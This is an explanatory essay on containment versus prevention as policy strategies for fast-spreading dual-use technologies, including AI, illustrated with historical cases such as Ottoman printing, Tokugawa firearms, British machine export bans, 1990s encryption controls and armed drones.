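# Containment versus prevention as strategies for fast-spreading dual-use technologies

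## What prevention and containment mean

Some technologies do great good, can also do great harm, and become cheap and common soon after they are invented. A government can respond with two broad strategies. Prevention means trying to stop anyone from making the technology, or to keep it within a fixed set of holders indefinitely. Containment means accepting that the technology will spread, and working to slow this, limit its most dangerous forms and reduce the harm. Governments have faced this choice over nuclear and chemical weapons, dangerous pathogens and, most recently, artificial intelligence. Much of the argument about it is muddled because people use the same words for different goals, and so can disagree about whether a policy has succeeded.

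### Dual-use technology and proliferation

The term "dual-use" comes from arms control. In *Dual-use, quantum technologies, and responsible innovation*, Ten Holter and Wolf-Bauwens (2026) traced it to a 1993 text about weapons of mass destruction, the earliest they could find, which used it for products with legitimate applications that could also go into such weapons. Export law still distinguishes between civil and military use. According to EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls*, the official summary of the European Union's rules, a dual-use item is anything, including software, that has both kinds of use, and exporters need authorisation for listed items ranging from nuclear materials to computers, lasers and propulsion systems. Some dual-use items occur naturally. The Luxembourg government page *Definition of dual-use items*, on Guichet.lu, lists the Ebola virus as an example.

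Distinguishing civil from military uses misses many of the harms that worry people. Ammonium nitrate, an example in *Ethical prompting*, is used in both fertiliser and bombs, and the people who build the bombs often belong to no army. Ten Holter and Wolf-Bauwens mention a technique for spraying a bacterium that controls gypsy moths, which could also spray anthrax. A quantum scanner that looks for brain injuries in soldiers exposed to blasts is military but hard to call harmful. Recent writers have therefore tended to distinguish beneficial from harmful uses, as *Dual-Use and Trustworthy?* describes. In this sense, a dual-use technology has both beneficial and seriously harmful uses, whoever the user is. Ten Holter and Wolf-Bauwens go further and think the label cannot support a moral verdict at all, since the same device may deserve different judgements in different hands. Their objection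 does little to weaken the definition, because containment and prevention both concern who gets the technology and what they do with it.

Proliferation is the spread of a technology or capability to more states, groups or people. The word is used mostly for weapons. EA Forum's *Proliferation* notes that for biotechnology or AI people sometimes prefer "diffusion", a milder-sounding word for the same process. Nuclear specialists also speak of "vertical" proliferation, which Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear Nonproliferation* explains as a state improving the weapons it already has. The concern here is "horizontal" proliferation, the spread to new holders. Nonproliferation means preventing the further spread of something that some already hold. The glossary of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security organisation, uses the term only for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons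 and the means of delivering them, but writers on AI have since borrowed it.

### Four stages at which a society can act

A technology has to pass through several stages before it hurts anyone, and people can intervene at each. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) lists them as development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact. It separates the last two because a break-in to an arms manufacturer's computers and the later sale of the stolen designs call for different remedies. For most purposes four stages are enough: invention, spread, use and harm. Prevention works at the first two and containment at the last three.

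The US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases funded two studies that altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it passes more easily between mammals. *Dual-use decision making* notes that the scientists gave public-health reasons for the work from the outset.

At the invention stage, a funder can refuse the grant, or a government can forbid the whole class of experiment. If that works, it removes every later danger, but it also gives up whatever the experiment would have taught about the next pandemic. It depends on someone seeing the danger in advance, which can be hard. For example, the lead researcher on a mousepox study that alarmed biosecurity specialists had been involved in an Australian government effort to control rabbits. Policy has nonetheless moved towards this stage. Earlier rules relied on export controls and on duties for people who handle dangerous agents. *Negotiating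 the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* recounts how attention shifted from the technologies to the research itself after an influential US report of 2004.

Once the strain exists, the question is who else gets it or the method for making it. States in the Australia Group, formed in 1985, coordinate export controls on organisms, laboratory equipment and chemical ingredients. Companies that synthesise DNA to order can screen requests for the sequences of known pathogens. These are supply-side measures, which make a technology harder to get. Demand-side measures make people want it less, as when a military alliance leaves a state feeling safe without such weapons. Supply-side measures work best where there is a chokepoint, an input so hard to make or replace that whoever controls it can control the technology. Enriched uranium is the usual example. A virus has no comparable chokepoint, because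 it copies itself and the instructions for making it can be shared as text.

At this stage, governments use the same tools for prevention and containment, but with different goals. Prevention is meant to stop any new laboratory from ever acquiring the strain, while containment is meant to reduce the number that acquire it and delay those that do.

Bernardi and colleagues say the use stage begins when someone releases the virus, deliberately or by accident. They describe two ways to make harmful use rarer. One is to obstruct it, for example with locks and guards where the strain is stored. The other is to deter it with a credible threat of punishment, whether prosecution for a person or retaliation against a state.

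If the virus gets out anyway, the remaining task is to limit the harm. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner lists measures suited to this stage: disease monitoring, stockpiles of protective equipment, antivirals that work against many viruses, and factories that can scale up vaccine production quickly. Together these make up a society's resilience, its ability to resist, absorb and recover from harm. They also work against natural outbreaks, so the money is not wasted if no laboratory strain ever escapes.

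The stage at which a measure acts depends on which technology one is tracking. Suppose the worry is an AI model that could teach a novice to make the flu strain. If the technology is the virus, screening DNA orders is a control on spread. If it is the AI model, the same screening acts at the use stage, because the novice already has the model and is looking for materials. Bernardi and colleagues concede that one case can fit their chain in several equally valid ways, so any claim that a society has "prevented" or "contained" something needs to specify what that thing is.

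They group development and diffusion as the stages where people can modify the capability, and use "adaptation" for everything after that. The analogy is with climate policy, where mitigation cuts emissions and adaptation prepares for a warmer world. Containment is broader than adaptation in this sense because it includes slowing the spread.

### Three aims of prevention

Preventing a technology can mean stopping anyone from building it, limiting it to a few holders, or ensuring that those who hold it never use it. The third aim overlaps with containment, which also applies once a technology is in use.

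Arms-control treaties combine these aims in different proportions. The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling germ weapons. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, signed in 1968, mostly limits which states have nuclear weapons. States without them agree not to seek them, and states that have them agree not to pass them on, although the latter also commit to negotiate towards eliminating their own.

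The nerve agent sarin shows that the aim of preventing a weapon's use can succeed even after the aim of preventing its development has failed. According to NTI, German chemists discovered sarin while trying to make stronger pesticides, and Germany developed it as a weapon but never used it in the Second World War. The aim of keeping it to a few states had also failed by the time the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released low-quality sarin in the Tokyo subway decades later, killing 12 people and injuring hundreds by NTI's count. Nuclear weapons have a similarly mixed record, since several states have built them but none has used one in war since 1945.

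The aims are separable, but they depend on each other. States often hold back from using a weapon because they fear retaliation, but the Federation of American Scientists points out that a terrorist group has no territory to retaliate against. Non-use should therefore be harder to sustain once a weapon reaches such groups, and the Tokyo attack is consistent with this. However, it is only one attack, and states are not reliably restrained either. Iraq may have used sarin in its war with Iran.

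"Only a few hold it" can also mean a fairly large group. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call for nonproliferation of AI capabilities that could serve as weapons, to keep them from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. They do not expect to deny advanced AI to the great powers, which they would restrain mainly through the threat that rivals will sabotage any project that looks like a bid for dominance.

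A prevention policy must also specify how much of a technology to hold back. Toner distinguishes two kinds of target. A fixed-capability target means keeping a given level of capability, such as the ability to help a novice hack a power grid, out of reach however cheap it becomes. A frontier target covers only the most advanced systems at any moment, so it moves as they improve. A government can therefore meet a frontier target every year while the capability that first worried it becomes available on ordinary laptops.

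### When a delay counts as success

An export control might keep a technology from a dozen states for five years, after which all of them acquire it. That control failed if the government meant to exclude them for good, but it may have succeeded if the government wanted five years to develop a vaccine or repair vulnerable software.

Toner's proposal for AI rests on this difference. Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a dangerous capability first appearing and its becoming widely available, and the point of a restriction is to lengthen that time. AI companies have tended to keep their newest models private, and open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, have matched them only after a lag. Toner supports that lag but opposes trying to make it permanent, which Toner thinks would be ineffective and damaging to freedom. Kapoor and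 Narayanan (2026), in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, dislike restrictions more than Toner does but reach a similar position. They think controls on AI can gain a few months at most, and they can accept some mild ones, such as voluntary testing before release, if defenders get more time to prepare.

Toner reports that many people who call for AI nonproliferation, when pressed, want something like a one- or two-year delay in open releases rather than a permanent ban. (Toner takes Hendrycks and colleagues to mean a permanent one.) Opponents take the call as a demand for indefinite control, with the surveillance that would require, and argue against that. So two people who seem to disagree about prevention and containment would sometimes support the same regulation.

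Not every delay is a success. If nobody develops the vaccine or repairs the software during the five years, containment has failed along with prevention, and the harm has only been postponed. Once a ban has collapsed, its supporters can always say that it gained time, but the claim is much more credible if they said beforehand how the time would be used. The distinction between containment and prevention blurs when a delay is very long. A control that held for a century would technically be a delay, but hardly anyone would call it one.

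### Other meanings of "containment"

The term "containment" was used earlier in foreign policy. In 1947 the American diplomat George Kennan, writing anonymously in *Foreign Affairs*, urged "a long-term, patient but firm and vigilant containment of Russian expansive tendencies". The Council on Foreign Relations' *George Kennan and the Long Telegram* recounts that the idea guided US policy towards the Soviet Union for four decades. That policy was aimed at a rival state, and Kennan wanted to stop Soviet expansion by meeting Soviet pressure with counterforce wherever it appeared. Containment of a technology accepts that the technology will spread and tries to manage the spread, so Cold War containment is closer to nonproliferation than technology containment is.

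AI researchers use "containment" in a much narrower sense. *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) uses it to mean confining a single system during testing, so that it cannot tamper with its surroundings without permission or corrupt what the testers observe. A laboratory could confine a system perfectly in this way and still publish it afterward for anyone to copy.

Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind, uses "containment" in the sense most likely to cause confusion. In *Technology’s unintended consequences require a "containment" solution. But how?* (2023), he defines it as the ability to "control, limit, and, if need be, close down technologies" at any stage, and he expressly includes stopping a technology from proliferating in the first place. *AI can be an extraordinary force for good* (2023) describes containment as a set of technical, social and legal guardrails, with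 outright sealing only for extreme cases such as rogue malware or pathogens. Suleyman's containment thus covers all four stages, and prevention is one part of it.

This changes what counts as a failure of containment. In Air University's review of *The Coming Wave*, the 2023 book that both of those passages come from, Brad Worley cites the Ottoman Empire's attempt to restrict the printing press, one of the book's examples of failed containment. In the narrower vocabulary, that was an attempt at prevention. Its failure is evidence that the press was hard to keep out, but little evidence of whether a society that let the press in could have limited the damage.

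*The Coming Wave*, by Suleyman and Bhaskar, opens with a chapter titled "Containment Is Not Possible" and later has one titled "Containment Must Be Possible". *AI's Wave* (2024), a review by Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs in Issues in Science and Technology, treats this reversal as the arc of the whole argument. The book begins with the broad claim that "controlling, curbing, or even stopping" the coming technologies appears impossible. Failed bans are direct evidence about stopping a technology but much weaker evidence about curbing one. Suleyman's own proposals include export controls to buy time, which are containment in the narrower sense of curbing.

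## Past attempts to stop a technology from spreading

*Containment for AI* (Suleyman, 2024) treats the spread of technology as something close to a natural law. Europe had one printing press of Gutenberg's kind in the 1440s and around 1,000 fifty years later. Carl Benz sold only 69 cars in the eight years after he invented the first practical one, and a little over a century later the world had more than two billion internal combustion engines. But nobody tried very hard to stop cars, and the useful evidence on whether governments can hold a technology back comes from cases where someone did try.

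Most of the commonly cited examples come from Suleyman and Bhaskar's *The Coming Wave*. P2P Foundation's *Technological Containment*, a short summary of the book, lists resistance to the printing press, the crossbow, and the flying shuttle (a device that sped up hand weaving), as well as resistance to foreign technology by Japan's Tokugawa shogunate in the seventeenth century and China's Qianlong emperor in the eighteenth. According to the summary, none of these efforts worked in the long run. The book also cites Elizabeth I's opposition to new knitting machines and an Ottoman ban on printing. Qureshi (2023), reviewing the book, highlights the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machinery. Brookings' *History's message about regulating AI* uses a similar example, opening with a sixteenth-century English vicar who warned his congregation that if they did not root out printing, printing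 would root them out.

Several historical conflicts over technology and trade were not attempts to stop a technology from spreading. The church council that condemned the crossbow in 1139 forbade its use against Christians but did not stop anyone from making one. Weavers, not the government, fought the flying shuttle, and its inventor, John Kay, moved to France. According to the traditional account, Elizabeth I refused William Lee a patent on his stocking-knitting frame, which denied him a monopoly but did not outlaw the machine. The Luddites attacked machines that their employers already owned, and Parliament took the employers' side. The Qianlong Emperor rejected a British request for wider trade in 1793, which was a decision about trade in general.

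Historians have rejected much of the popular accounts of Ottoman printing and Japanese guns, although these cases look more like state bans on a particular technology. Britain's laws against the export of machines and the emigration of skilled workers, American controls on encryption, and international controls on missiles and drones are better documented examples of how technologies spread despite restrictions.

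### Printing in the Ottoman Empire

According to the usual account, Sultan Bayezid II banned printing in the 1480s, his son Selim I renewed the ban in 1515, and Istanbul had no sanctioned press until 1727. The History of Information reference page *Sultan Bayezid II Prohibits Turks from Printing* presents the ban as fact and dates it to 1484. Other versions give 1483 or 1485.

*Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (Schwartz, 2017) concludes that the Ottoman ban on printing was a "rumor" that began in early modern Europe, passed to Ottoman writers in the nineteenth century and became accepted as fact in the twentieth. Kathryn Schwartz, a historian, looked into the claim because she had come across many Ottoman decrees but never that one (Blair, 2023). No copy survives of either decree said to have imposed the ban. The earliest source she found was André Thevet, a French friar who wrote in 1584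 that Bayezid had forbidden the Turks, on pain of death, to use printed books. Thevet knew no Arabic, and Blair adds that he had published another man's account of a voyage to the New World and been sued by him. The story also changed as people repeated it, since Thevet described a ban on using printed books and the modern version describes a ban on operating a press.

Schwartz found two surviving decrees about printing, and neither bans it. In 1588 Murad III ordered his officials to protect two European merchants who were selling printed books in Arabic, Persian and Turkish, because people had been seizing their goods. In 1727 Ahmed III permitted İbrahim Müteferrika, a convert to Islam who had risen at court, to print in Istanbul.

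Some narrower restriction may still have existed. *Printing banned by Islam?* (Pearse, 2009) reproduces the main testimony, which is contradictory. The French traveller Nicolas de Nicolay reported that Jewish refugees from Spain and Portugal had set up presses in Turkey and printed in Greek, Latin, Italian, Spanish and Hebrew, but were not allowed to print in Turkish or Arabic. A Habsburg diplomat wrote in 1560 that the Turks had readily adopted cannon but did not print because they believed their scriptures would stop being scriptures if printed. Count Marsigli, who lived among Ottoman soldiers as a prisoner of war and spoke their language, denied that any prohibition existed. He wrote that the Turks wanted to protect the livelihoods of copyists, of whom he counted ninety thousand in Constantinople.

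Pearse thinks the missing decrees are a technical detail and that there was a ban in practice, because the 1727 decree reads as permission for something new and foreigners had been offering to set up presses for years. The decree partly supports him. Müteferrika needed a religious ruling as well as the sultan's consent, scholars had to check his proofs, and he could not print works on law, theology, the interpretation of the Koran or the traditions of the Prophet.

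Permission to print had only a small effect, though, and it should have had a large one if a ban had been the main obstacle. One nineteenth-century account credits Müteferrika with printing sixteen works before his death. Ayalon, in *The Arabic Print Revolution*, dates the real start of printing in the empire's Turkish- and Arabic-speaking parts to the nineteenth century. This evidence is imperfect because the decree did not permit religious books, for which demand was probably greatest. Still, it suggests that weak demand and the copyists' interests held printing back at least as much as any law.

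Jewish and Armenian presses were working in Istanbul well before Müteferrika's, and a Christian cleric printed religious texts in Arabic at Aleppo from 1706 to 1711. *Did the Ottomans Print Arabic-Script Texts Before the 18th Century?* (2025) presents tax receipts from the 1690s that were block-printed in Arabic script. The government may have ordered them, or forgers may have made them. About 240 years separate the supposed decree from Müteferrika's permission, not the three hundred often cited, and nobody can say how much of that gap a prohibition caused.

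### Firearms in Tokugawa Japan

Japan differs from the failures in this section because the best-known account of its guns describes a success. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin, an English professor at Dartmouth College, argued that the Japanese stopped using firearms for more than two hundred years after 1637 and went back to the sword. Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun?*, suggests that the book appealed to readers who hoped the world might give up nuclear weapons. In the United States, supporters of gun control still cite it to show that disarmament can work, while opponents cite it to show that disarmament takes a dictatorship.

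Japanese historians have dismissed Perrin's thesis since the 1980s, largely because village and domain records list so many guns. In major parts of the Kumamoto domain, peasants had 1,630 firearms in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. The 955 households of Shiiba, a mountain district, owned 436 in 1745 and 586 in 1836. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, peasants held more than 1,000 guns and the warrior class held 200. Samurai Archives, a wiki on Japanese history, cites estimates of 150,000 to 200,000 guns in circulation at any one time.

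The American historian David Howell also disagrees with Perrin. In Howell's account, villagers came to see guns more as farm equipment than as weapons, and used them to kill or scare off animals that ate their crops. From the 1840s, people alarmed by masterless samurai and other wanderers began to treat guns as weapons again.

Perrin's readers often begin the history of Japanese gun control with the Sword Hunt of 1588, in which the warlord Hideyoshi Toyotomi ordered peasants to surrender their arms. The first article of the order lists firearms, but the second mentions only swords. Enomoto, drawing on the historian Hisashi Fujiki, describes a policy meant mostly to stop peasants from wearing swords, so that everyone could tell who was a warrior. Local lords applied it unevenly. *Guns in Early Modern Japan*, a text from the Japanese government ministry MLIT, describes strict limits on making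 and owning guns under the Tokugawa shogunate, which took power in 1603. These limits worked largely through licensing. Lords kept registers, and villages decided who could be trusted with a weapon. One village refused to renew a man's permission because it judged him selfish.

In Japan, the strictest rules on guns covered shooting people. An ordinance of 1610 forbade villagers to use bows, spears or guns in quarrels over land and water, and threatened to annihilate any village that did. Lords generally avoided firing on peasants, and peasants who took guns to protests mostly used them for signalling. The main exception was the Amakusa uprising of 1637–8, when both sides shot to kill. Officials confiscated 324 firearms from surviving rebels in one domain, but a new lord returned them in 1639.

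Japan's shogunate practised containment in the narrow sense, not prevention. Peasants could own guns legally, so there were few restrictions to evade. The controls weakened in the nineteenth century, when growing numbers of landless people, some of them outlaws, obtained guns illegally. Strict disarmament came after 1945, under the Allied occupation. By March 1946 the authorities had confiscated nearly 396,000 rifles and 384,000 hunting rifles, which suggests that the country had not given up guns.

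Japan's shogunate limited the foreign technology entering the country by restricting overseas trade for more than two centuries, until American warships pressed it to open its ports in the 1850s. Guns, which had arrived from abroad in the 1540s, remained in Japan throughout.

### British machines and the people who could build them

Britain led the world in textile machinery and wanted to keep that lead. Jeremy (1973), in *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States*, counts ten major laws between 1695 and 1799 against exporting machines or luring skilled workers abroad. The first concerned the knitting frame, whose inventor Elizabeth I had supposedly turned away a century earlier. Later acts dealt with metalworkers, textile tools, and equipment for making paper, glass, pottery and leather. From 1749 it was a crime to entice a worker in any British or Irish manufacture to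 emigrate, and an act of 1799 dealt specifically with coal miners. The penalties were heavy, including a £500 fine and a year in prison under an Irish law of 1785 for recruiting textile workers to go abroad.

Foreign governments sought this knowledge. John Holker, a Catholic from near Manchester who supported the exiled Stuart kings, spent decades gathering samples and recruiting English workmen for the French state. ERIH's *On Early Technology Transfer* presents a series of the British acts as a response. Witnesses told a parliamentary committee in 1824 that French manufacturers or their agents had visited English workshops, probably during meal breaks, and offered high wages. Some recruits later returned to England for their French employers to fetch newer machines and more workers.

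The United States recruited more openly. In 1788 Pennsylvania paid £100 to John Hague, who had brought it a machine for preparing cotton. Samuel Slater, a Derbyshire mill worker, read about the reward in a newspaper, decided to emigrate, and later helped start the cotton industry in Rhode Island. Francis Cabot Lowell of Massachusetts toured British mills in 1810–11 and came home with the design of the power loom. Customs officers could not find what these men had memorized. Samuel Mearbeck, who had reached Boston by 1817 with his cutlery tools, wrote to his mother that the American customs men asked whether he had sworn a false oath to get out of England. He answered with a line of satirical verse blaming whoever imposes an oath, and they laughed and asked him to repeat it so they could write it down.

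Machines were of limited use without skilled workers. Someone shipped a spinning mule, then the most advanced spinning machine, to Philadelphia in 1783, but the man who had built the city's first known spinning jenny could not put it together. British engineers argued over this point before Parliament in the 1820s. The London toolmaker Henry Maudslay thought the French needed only drawings from an encyclopaedia. Manchester manufacturers replied that nothing short of a full-size machine would do, and William Fairbairn, a millwright, said that the French had obtained English machines and still failed to set them working. If they were right, stopping the spread depended on controlling skilled workers, who were much harder to hold at the border than machines.

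The laws also worked against some British interests. To reduce unemployment, Parliament let makers of the wire-toothed cards used to comb wool go on exporting them. *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977), which draws on Board of Trade records, found that the policy became more contradictory and harder to enforce over time, despite officials' great ingenuity. Parliament ended the ban on artisans' emigration in 1824 but kept some control over machinery exports through customs law, with the Board of Trade handling applications, until 1843.

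Philadelphia had a spinning jenny about five years after James Hargreaves patented the machine in 1770. Richard Arkwright's water-powered spinning frame of 1769 took longer. The Philadelphia inventor William Pollard applied for an American patent on a version of it in 1790. Lowell's power loom came about 25 years after the first British patent for a power loom. The laws were not the only cause of these delays. Jeremy attributes the pace in Philadelphia to market forces and technical constraints as well as official encouragement and obstruction, and Britain and America were at war for part of the period.

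### Strong encryption in the 1990s

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A person without the key can try every possible one, but each extra bit (binary digit) in the key doubles the work. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and a 128-bit key has 2⁸⁸ times as many, which is too many for any computer to try.

For most of the 1990s, American companies could freely export encryption products with keys of about 40 bits, but they needed permission to export much stronger ones and seldom got it. The law classed strong encryption as a munition. Officials argued that it would let criminals communicate without the police being able to listen, and intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign messages. The government also tried to weaken encryption at home. In 1993 it proposed the Clipper chip, a device for encrypting telephone calls.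 Federal agencies would hold copies of the keys in case they needed to decrypt the calls, and few people bought one.

The mathematics of RSA, the best-known method for exchanging messages without first sharing a secret key, had been public since three MIT researchers published it in the 1970s. In 1991 the programmer Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that gave ordinary computer users strong encryption. Copies appeared on the internet and soon spread abroad. Federal investigators spent about three years considering whether Zimmermann had broken the Arms Export Control Act, and dropped the case in early 1996 without charging him.

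US export controls on encryption were hard to apply to code that could be printed. In 1994 the State Department allowed the engineer Philip Karn to export a textbook containing encryption source code, but not a disk holding the same code. PGP's developers used this distinction to export their program legally. They printed its source code in books, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and rebuilt the software. Protesters also wore the RSA code on T-shirts.

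Foreign firms were free to sell what American firms could not. A team at George Washington University counted 805 foreign encryption products from 35 countries in 1999. By then, 40-bit keys offered buyers little protection. In 1997 a Berkeley student, Ian Goldberg, had needed only three and a half hours to break one on a network of ordinary workstations. American software companies therefore complained that the government was making them sell a defective product.

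In 1995, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued the government for the right to publish an encryption program he had written as a graduate student. A federal judge agreed with him that source code was speech under the First Amendment, and an appeals panel upheld the ruling in May 1999. The appeals court withdrew that opinion so that more of its judges could rehear the case, but the government changed the rules before they did. In a second case, brought by the law professor Peter Junger, another appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code.

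The executive branch had been loosening its export controls on encryption in stages. In 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's control, and the government let companies export 56-bit products if they promised to build in a way for officials to recover keys. In January 2000 the Commerce Department let companies sell encryption of any strength to most non-government customers abroad after a single technical review. It is hard to tell how far the courts forced these changes, since industry lobbying and foreign competition also created pressure for looser controls.

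US export controls barely delayed people abroad who were determined to get strong encryption, since they had it in 1991. The delay was longer for people who relied on the encryption built into their software. Web browsers reached a mass market in the mid-1990s, and for about five years the standard international versions of American browsers had weak encryption. Some of that weakness outlasted the controls. In 2015, security researchers showed that many servers still accepted the old export-grade keys and that an attacker could trick modern browsers into using them.

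### Missiles and armed drones since 1987

In 1987 seven industrial democracies set up the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal agreement on export rules that now has 35 members. Its strictest category covers rockets and unmanned aircraft that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres, which the founders took to be roughly the minimum for delivering a simple nuclear weapon. Members are supposed to refuse nearly all such exports. The regime has no treaty or inspectors, and China, Iran and North Korea are not members.

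Missiles spread through countries outside the group. North Korea obtained Soviet-designed Scud missiles from Egypt, learned to copy them, and sold missiles and know-how to Iran, Syria and Pakistan. Iran then supplied missiles to armed movements such as the Houthis in Yemen.

Export rules that treated large drones as missiles did not stop armed drones from spreading. The United States first fired missiles from a drone in combat in 2001. When it declined to sell armed drones to several Middle Eastern governments, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Jordan bought Chinese ones. Turkey, which had also failed to get American armed drones, developed the Bayraktar TB2, which more than thirty countries have ordered. It carries about 150 kilograms, far below the threshold for the strictest export controls. In 2020 the United States stopped applying the near-ban on exports to drones that fly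 slower than 800 kilometres an hour, largely because American manufacturers were losing sales.

Around 2010 only a handful of states, including the United States, Israel and Britain, had armed drones, but several dozen have them now. Precise counts have become less useful because a hobby quadcopter carrying a grenade is also an armed drone. By 2017 Islamic State was dropping explosives from shop-bought drones over Mosul, and Russia and Ukraine now build small attack drones in the millions, largely from commercial parts.

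The trade in complete military drones is more concentrated than this might suggest. *Most U.S. drone shipments went to Ukraine while Iran's went to Russia* (Udinmwen, 2026) cites figures from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute showing that the United States and Iran account for 86% of global military drone exports. Of the two, only the United States belongs to the Missile Technology Control Regime, and they have been arming opposite sides of the war in Ukraine.

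Some governments have turned to restricting exports of drone components. Updated Chinese export controls, which took effect on 18 November 2026, target parts including drone engines, autopilots and communication systems (Militarnyi, *China to Tighten Export Controls on Drone Engines, Autopilots and Communication Systems*, 2026). China dominates the market for many of these components, so it comes closer to controlling the supply of drones than the missile regime's members ever did. It is too early to tell what effect the new rules will have.

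Other pressure targets the use of armed drones. *Armed drones pose growing threat to civilians worldwide* (Alsaidi, 2026), a report for Syria's state news agency, ranks them among the most serious dangers to civilians in war zones. In October, campaign groups raised the subject at the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee in the *Joint Civil Society Statement on Armed Drones* (Article 36, 2026).

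Large armed drones began to spread widely roughly a decade after the first American strikes. American reluctance to sell them probably accounts for some of that delay, but China and Turkey also needed the time to build competitive aircraft. The regime did not delay the spread of small drones, because its rules were not written for them.

### The five cases compared

The delays in the table are rough, and all of them include time that would have passed without any restriction.

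| Case | Restriction | Route of leakage | Length of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ottoman printing | Bans of 1483 and 1515 that probably never existed; perhaps a bar on printing in Turkish and Arabic; limits on religious books from 1727 | Jewish, Armenian and Christian presses; imported books | About 240 years to the first officially approved Muslim-run press, mostly for other reasons |
| Tokugawa guns | Licensing of ownership and harsh penalties for shooting people; no general ban | Little to leak, since peasants owned guns legally; illicit guns in the nineteenth century | None for ownership; about two centuries of restraint in use |
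| British machines and artisans | Laws of 1695–1799 against exporting machines and recruiting workers; the last controls ended in 1843 | Emigrating workers, foreign recruiters, visitors who memorised designs, smuggled machines | About 5 to 25 years, depending on the machine |
| Strong encryption | US export limits on key length, relaxed in 2000 | Internet copies, printed source code, foreign products | Almost none for determined users; about five years for ordinary buyers of American software |
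| Missiles and armed drones | Export rules since 1987, strictest above 500 kg and 300 km | Suppliers outside the regime, designs below the threshold, commercial parts | About a decade for large armed drones; none for small ones |

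## Cases where restraint worked, and what the failures prove

People who think prevention is hopeless usually argue from history. Rulers, guilds and churches tried to stop one technology after another, but the technologies spread because people wanted them, someone abroad would supply them, and knowledge is hard to lock up. On this view, prevention will fail again because these conditions hold almost everywhere, including for new technologies.

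In *The Futility of Prohibition*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly describes looking for every large-scale ban of the last thousand years. The targets included crossbows, large sailing ships, bathtubs, blood transfusions, vaccines and the internet. Kelly concludes that societies adopt new technologies by default and find it very hard to refuse them. Suleyman and Bhaskar reach a similar conclusion, with one exception, nuclear weapons, which they think the world has only partly contained.

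### The technologies that left no trace

Whether past attempts at restraint failed depends on which attempts one counts. Brad Worley's Air University review of *The Coming Wave* relays Suleyman's point that 24 earlier general-purpose technologies all spread around the world. But economists define a general-purpose technology partly by how widely people use it, so a list of them excludes any technology that people stopped from spreading.

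In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who works on AI governance, argues that people remember dangerous new weapons and broken treaties but largely forget technologies dropped at the planning stage. His examples include the physicist Edward Teller's idea for a ten-gigaton nuclear bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and OGAS, a Soviet plan for a national computer network that a state committee blocked. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned radiological "death dust". The American military put hundreds of millions of copper needles into orbit in 1963 to reflect radio signals, then dropped the scheme.

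Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases but says that many need much more analysis. At least one of them, a supposed 250-year Tokugawa ban on firearms, fails because Japanese peasants continued to own guns legally.

A more serious difficulty is that forgoing a ten-gigaton bomb took little restraint, since smaller bombs could already destroy any target. Maas rightly replies that people too readily assume in hindsight that an abandoned technology was never viable. In a few cases the people in charge do seem to have worried about risk, treaty commitments or their country's standing. But the cases that count most against the argument from history are those where somebody badly wanted the technology.

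AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-run effects of AI, has looked for such cases. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* defines them as situations where an actor could have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but held back because of harms to others. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* describes the three cases the group has investigated.

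One case is geoengineering, which here means cooling the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. AI Impacts estimates that it could be worth $1–10 trillion a year and cost $1–10 billion. Scientists and campaign groups opposed even small experiments, and the lack of experiments then became a reason to call the technique unproven. But the taboo was fragile. After the editor of a major climate journal broke it in 2006, papers on the subject increased more than twentyfold in two years.

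Nuclear power is another case. Many countries have banned it or regulated it heavily, and AI Impacts estimates that this loses some of them billions of dollars and thousands of lives a year. AI Impacts also thinks safety oversight raised the cost of building American plants tenfold. Its paper *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* notes that no reactor started in the United States after 1978 entered service until 2023, and uses this to show that progress can stop in one field while it continues elsewhere.

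The third is the human challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have brought Covid vaccines forward by more than a month. Nobody ran one for Covid until regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route. AI Impacts attributes the delay to people blaming regulators for approving something harmful but giving them little credit for approving something useful.

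The group acknowledges the main weakness of these cases, which is that it is unclear who could have captured the value. A vaccine maker would not have earned much more by saving thousands of lives a month earlier, so the actual incentive may have been closer to $10 billion than $1 trillion. The cases show that societies have forgone large benefits, but they are weaker evidence that anyone can hold back a determined government or company that expects to keep the gains.

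*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) adds cases where competitive pressure would be expected to be stronger. Human cloning and the genetic modification of embryos might make a country more competitive, yet hardly anyone pursues them, and countries held back without needing an explicit agreement. China jailed the scientist who announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018. But cloning is unreliable in animals, so ethics may not be the only reason for the restraint.

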